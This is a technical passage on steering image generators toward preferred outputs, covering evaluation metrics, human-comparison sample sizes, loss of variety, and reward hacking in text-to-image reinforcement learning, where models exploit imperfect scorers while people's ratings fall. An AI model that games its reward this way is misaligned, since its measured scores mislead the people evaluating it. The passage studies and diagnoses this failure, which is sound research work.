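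Another technique reduced errors only when the unwanted images were scarce. Yoon and colleagues trained five classifiers, each on all the scarce images and a different random selection of the common ones, and multiplied their scores so that a low score from any classifier counted heavily against an image. They found the reverse arrangement ineffective when the wanted images were scarce.

They also compared guidance with rejection, using the classifier from the first round of the fish task. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, rejection kept 28.2% of the images, and 32.0% of those were unwanted, compared with 17.8% under guidance. These figures imply that the classifier accepted about 61% of the wanted images and 13% of the unwanted ones. If it had the same error rates when only 0.055% of the images were wanted, only about 0.26% of the images it accepted would be wanted.

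Getting the first examples would also take much longer. Finding ten sixes in an unguided model's output would take about 18,000 labels, or five hours at one label per second, compared with about 100 labels for ten zeros. Starting with real examples from the training data could be faster.

In *PC-Diffusion*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the guiding classifier on pairs instead of labels. Its loss resembles DPO's, but replaces the log-ratio between the generator and the reference with the change in the classifier's log-score over one denoising step. They trained only the small classifier and kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen. If the score falls after a denoising step, the sampler goes back and tries again, up to five times.

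Across two sets of prompts and four automatic scorers, PC-Diffusion won more than half its comparisons with Diffusion-DPO in seven of eight cases, with win rates from 43% to 71%. No people judged the results. Wang and colleagues used general image preferences from *Pick-a-Pic*, so they did not test the method on rare data. They also set the guidance weight to 25,000, whereas a weight of 1 would approximate the distribution in their theorem. A designer therefore cannot use the theorem to predict the share of sixes from the sampler they tested.

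## Checking the result

The designer needs several measures, including some not used in training, because desired share alone doesn't measure variety. A generator that draws the same perfect zero every time has a desired share of 100%, but the user gets none of the differences found among handwritten zeros.

### What to measure

The desired share is only as reliable as the classifier that counts the zeros. An ordinary digit classifier assigns every image to one of ten digits, so it will count some smudges as zeros. The designer can check the share by labelling a random sample of outputs by hand. If a sample of 300 images contains only zeros, the designer can be 95% confident that zeros make up at least 99% of the output.

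FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of 2,048 features of the real and generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The result depends on which real images are used to compute $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$. For example, if the only feature equals 1 for zeros and 0 for other digits, an unsteered generator scores a perfect 0 against all the training digits, while a perfect zeros-only generator scores 0.90. Against the real zeros alone, the two scores swap. Using only the real zeros suits a user who wants only zeros, but a few dozen preferred images, such as the 25 sixes, are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features.

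FID against real zeros also gets worse if the generator produces repetitive images, but it combines blur and lack of variety in one number. The Vendi score measures variety alone. It is computed from a matrix of similarities between all pairs of images, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to one, and equals $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i)$. A hundred identical images score 1, and a hundred completely dissimilar ones score 100. A sample made up of copies of two completely dissimilar images scores 2 if they are equally common and 1.4 if one makes up 90% of the sample. The score can change with the sample size, so the designer should compare equal numbers of generated and real zeros.

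Measuring variety over the whole output would mix the narrowing the user wanted with narrowing they didn't want. The KL divergence from the data can be split into one part for changes in the class shares and another for changes within each class. Suppose half the real zeros are round and half are slanted. A generator that draws only round zeros has a divergence of 3.00 nats, of which 2.31 come from dropping the other digits, as the user wanted, and 0.69 from dropping the slanted zeros. Recall, the fraction of reference images that lie close to some generated image, has the same problem when measured against all the digits. A perfect zeros-only generator reaches only about 10% on that measure, but 100% against the real zeros. If the user prefers tidy zeros, though, losing some scrawled ones is also wanted, and only the user can decide how many.

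A generator that memorised the real zeros would do well on all these measures. To look for copies, Yao and colleagues found the five nearest training images by pixel distance. A copy shifted by two pixels can be farther away by this measure than a different zero in the same position, so the designer should also compare features from a recognition network. The distances also need a baseline, which the 980 zeros in MNIST's test set can provide because the generator never saw them. If generated zeros lie much closer to the training zeros than these do, the generator is probably copying. For DiCGAN and curated retraining, the search must cover the original data, because later rounds may replace it.

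### Circular evaluation

Suppose a designer uses the same classifier to make the comparisons and to count the successes, and it labels round sixes as zeros. Training then makes round sixes more common, and a generator that draws 60% zeros and 40% round sixes scores 100%. A larger test sample would not reveal the mistake, because the classifier would repeat it. Yao and colleagues' gene experiment had this weakness because it used one program both to simulate the user and to score the genes.

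To avoid the problem, the designer can set aside some human judgements before training that share no images, and preferably no judges, with the training comparisons. A second classifier, trained on these judgements, can count the successes. It should have a different design from the first, because similar networks tend to make similar mistakes. The designer should keep a further set of judgements for the final test and not use it to choose $\beta$ or the stopping point. Picking the best of 20 versions by their test scores would make the winner look better than it is.

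Even separate automatic judges can share a weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs they had assembled, in which one image was sound and the other had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets. Counting ties as half correct, the best scorer, ImageReward, was right 68% of the time. Human Preference Score v2 was right 53% of the time, and DeQA, the measure of image quality in several of the studies above, 51%. A steady DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that a generator still draws objects correctly.

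### How many human comparisons

The most direct test is to show new judges one image from the steered generator and one from the original, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better. If the steered generator wins 55% of the time, the designer needs enough answers to distinguish that from 50%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number is

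$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 780.$$

In practice that means about 800 answers, or roughly an hour of work at three to five seconds each. The number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| True win rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

These numbers hold only if the answers are independent. If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of $1+19\times0.05$, or 1.95, to about 1,500. Recruiting more people and asking each one fewer questions reduces that total.

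Comparing single images does not reveal repetition, because one perfect zero looks fine on its own even if the generator keeps producing the same one. The designer should also show judges 16 images from each generator at once and ask which set they prefer.

### Reward rising while people disagree

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, demonstrated reward hacking, or over-optimisation, on FLUX.1-dev. The reward came from a program that checked whether it could read the requested text in each image. Twenty-one people then compared four versions of the model on 20 sets of images, choosing the best in each set for overall quality:

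| Version | Text score | Chosen as best quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% |

The remaining votes were ties. Flow-GRPO had made the lettering large and upright, which made it easier for the program to read, but the rest of the picture lost detail. People rated the three tuned versions equal in text accuracy in 83% of votes, so they mostly did not notice the gain from 0.87 to 0.95. GDRO, which trains on stored groups of scored images, reached 0.87 without the loss of quality.

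Wang and colleagues also combined the text score with ratings from UnifiedReward. The combined score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 at the earlier Flow-GRPO version, then fell to 0.48 at the later one. A peak like this can be a sign to stop tuning. But people already preferred the untuned images for quality at that peak, so the combined score does not replace asking people.

Research on language models has described the rise and fall mathematically. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and measured the gold reward as training moved the language model away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain under reinforcement learning follows

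$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that value, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on pairs, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of success. Doing without a reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation.

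In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward at a given distance. For image generators, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that KL penalties and clipping delay reward hacking, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping leaves the causes of this hacking in place. The right limit varies by task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a $\beta$ of 6 led to collapse on text rendering, while 12 was stable. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, probably because correcting the number and position of objects requires larger changes to the image.

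How far it is worth moving also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model in which each sample's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

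where $p$ is the fraction of samples that suit a given prompt, or 1 if there are no prompts. The first limit comes from an inequality that bounds the gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ samples, and nobody has learned anything about the rest. Even a perfect choice among those $2M$ can beat the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$.

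With $p=1$, the second limit is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $4.9\sigma$ for 100,000, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The digit user may do better than the formula suggests, because a network that learns from a few zeros can recognise others, whereas in the model behind the formula, one sample's reward gives no information about another's.

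To find the turning point, the designer can save versions of the generator during training and collect new human comparisons for several of them. Plotting the results against KL divergence, as Lee and colleagues do with reward, shows whether one method gets better results at the same divergence or just trains faster.

### Traits that come along with the preference

Over-optimisation often exaggerates a trait that accompanies what people like. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image generator, with different rewards and tracked eight measures. Training on Human Preference Score v2 produced oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. Training on an object detector's score produced simple scenes that centred on one object and scored lower for beauty. Using both rewards gave steadier results, but the colours were still too strong.

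*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that common reward models overvalue bright light, high contrast and compositions centred on people. In its example, 500 steps of training on HPSv3 produced an attractive image that did not match details of the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that generators added unrequested people and drifted toward an animated style.

If a user prefers zeros in MNIST, the reward network might learn to reward ink instead, because zeros contain more ink on average than other digits. It would then steer the generator toward thick strokes. To check for this, the designer can measure stroke thickness before and after steering, and see whether the network scores a thin zero above a thick seven. Adding such pairs to the comparisons trains the network not to reward thickness.

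A second reward can also penalise a known defect. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to write an instruction that makes a vision-language model look for distortions. The resulting score was right on 80% of their 202 pairs. Adding it to Human Preference Score v2 during training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Why fine-tuning reduces variety

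A generator can become repetitive even when the reward is accurate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, identify two causes. One is the tilted target, which narrows as $\beta$ shrinks. The other is the gradient that training follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\left(r(x)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

The second term favours images that have become rarer than they were in the reference model. But the average includes only images that the current generator produces. If slanted zeros fall to 0.1% of the output, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain one, so the penalty can rarely restore them.

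Their method, DRIFT, makes three changes to group-relative training:

1. Generate twice as many images as needed and train on the half that are most alike, which leaves out extreme cases.
2. Add random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training.
3. Give each image a capped bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

The first change increased variety, although it sounds as if it would reduce it. Liu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt, and the model trained on the eight most similar had a diversity of 0.58, compared with 0.47 for the model trained on all 16. They measured diversity as the average squared distance between images in the feature space of DreamSim, a network fitted to human judgements of similarity.

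For the main test, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 45 common animals, with PickScore as the reward, then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The last column shows how much of the variety lost in ordinary fine-tuning DRIFT preserved:

| Measure of variety | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | DRIFT | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 52% |
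| CLIP features | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 20% |
| Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 19% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 12% |

DRIFT used DreamSim to calculate its bonus, so the first row is partly circular. In the other rows, DRIFT appears to have avoided at most a fifth of the loss. Liu and colleagues measured recall and FID against the untuned model's images, so any change from those images worsens both scores, even if the change is wanted. In a larger test with 100 prompts, DRIFT's FID was 2% to 4% worse on average than that of competing methods, although its reward and variety were higher.

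Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus does not change which generator is best. The theorem they rely on requires the bonus to cancel out by the end of generation, but their bonus still rewards each finished image for being different. An image with a reward of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.2, for example, scores higher than one with a reward of 1.0 and no bonus. The bonus can therefore change which generator is best, and this may be part of why it works.

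### When entropy stays constant

Language-model training often preserves variety by rewarding entropy in the model's choices at each step. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show why this does not work for flow models. The random sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size $s_t$ at each step, so the entropy of a step for an image with $n$ values is

$$H_t=\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,s_t^2).$$

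This formula doesn't depend on the network, so training changes where each step is centred but not how much noise the sampler adds. A generator can therefore add as much noise as before and still produce nearly the same zero every time, because later steps remove the differences.

Each update moves the generator toward a version of its previous distribution that gives more weight to high-reward images. The update reduces the KL divergence from the generator to that target, which heavily penalises producing images that are unlikely under the target but only lightly penalises leaving out some high-reward ones. Over many updates, the generator can settle on one kind of high-reward image and drop the others.

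Tan and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with what they call perceptual entropy. At each step, they take the sampler's result with and without the added noise, decode both into images, and compare the images' features in a recognition network. The bonus is larger when the features differ more relative to the size of the noise. This rewards turning random noise into differences that people would notice.

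FLUX.1-dev was trained with PickScore as the reward, then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The bonus in the last two rows used PickScore's features, while the Vendi score used DINO's. Training didn't use DINO or ImageReward, so the Vendi and ImageReward columns are both independent checks.

| Training | ImageReward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.38 | 2.82 |
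| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 1.29 | 3.64 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 1.36 | 2.74 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 1.45 | 4.10 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 1.34 | 6.41 |

At the smaller weight, the bonus recovered more than half of the lost variety and improved ImageReward, while adding only about 1% to the training time. At the larger weight, the images were more varied than the untuned model's. For the digit user, though, the right amount of variety is that of real handwritten zeros, and a generator that exceeds it may be drawing smudges.

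### From symptom to remedy

The right remedy depends on the fault, and fixing one fault can make another worse. For example, a stronger KL penalty can restore variety but limit the share of outputs that resemble the preferred part of the training data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired share unchanged | Too few useful comparisons, too strong a KL penalty, or a discriminator that cancels the preference | Check whether the critic or reward model ranks unused pairs correctly, and count the training groups that contain a preferred sample | Add pairs that include preferred samples, lower $\beta$, or put the ranking loss in the critic itself |
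| Blurred samples | Too few preferred training images, a weak generator, or repeated training on its own output | Compare samples from before steering and after each round | Pretrain on all the data, use a better generator, and keep real images in the training set |
| Repeated samples | Too weak a KL penalty, or no reward for variety | Compare the Vendi score of generated zeros with that of an equal number of real ones | Raise $\beta$, stop earlier, or add a variety bonus |
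| Reward rising while people disagree | Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward | Collect fresh human comparisons for several saved versions | Return to the best version, then retrain the reward model on comparisons of recent outputs |
| Unwanted trait alongside the preferred one | The trait and the preference occur together in the comparisons | Measure the trait in winners and losers, and in outputs before and after steering | Add pairs in which the preferred sample lacks the trait, or penalise the trait directly |
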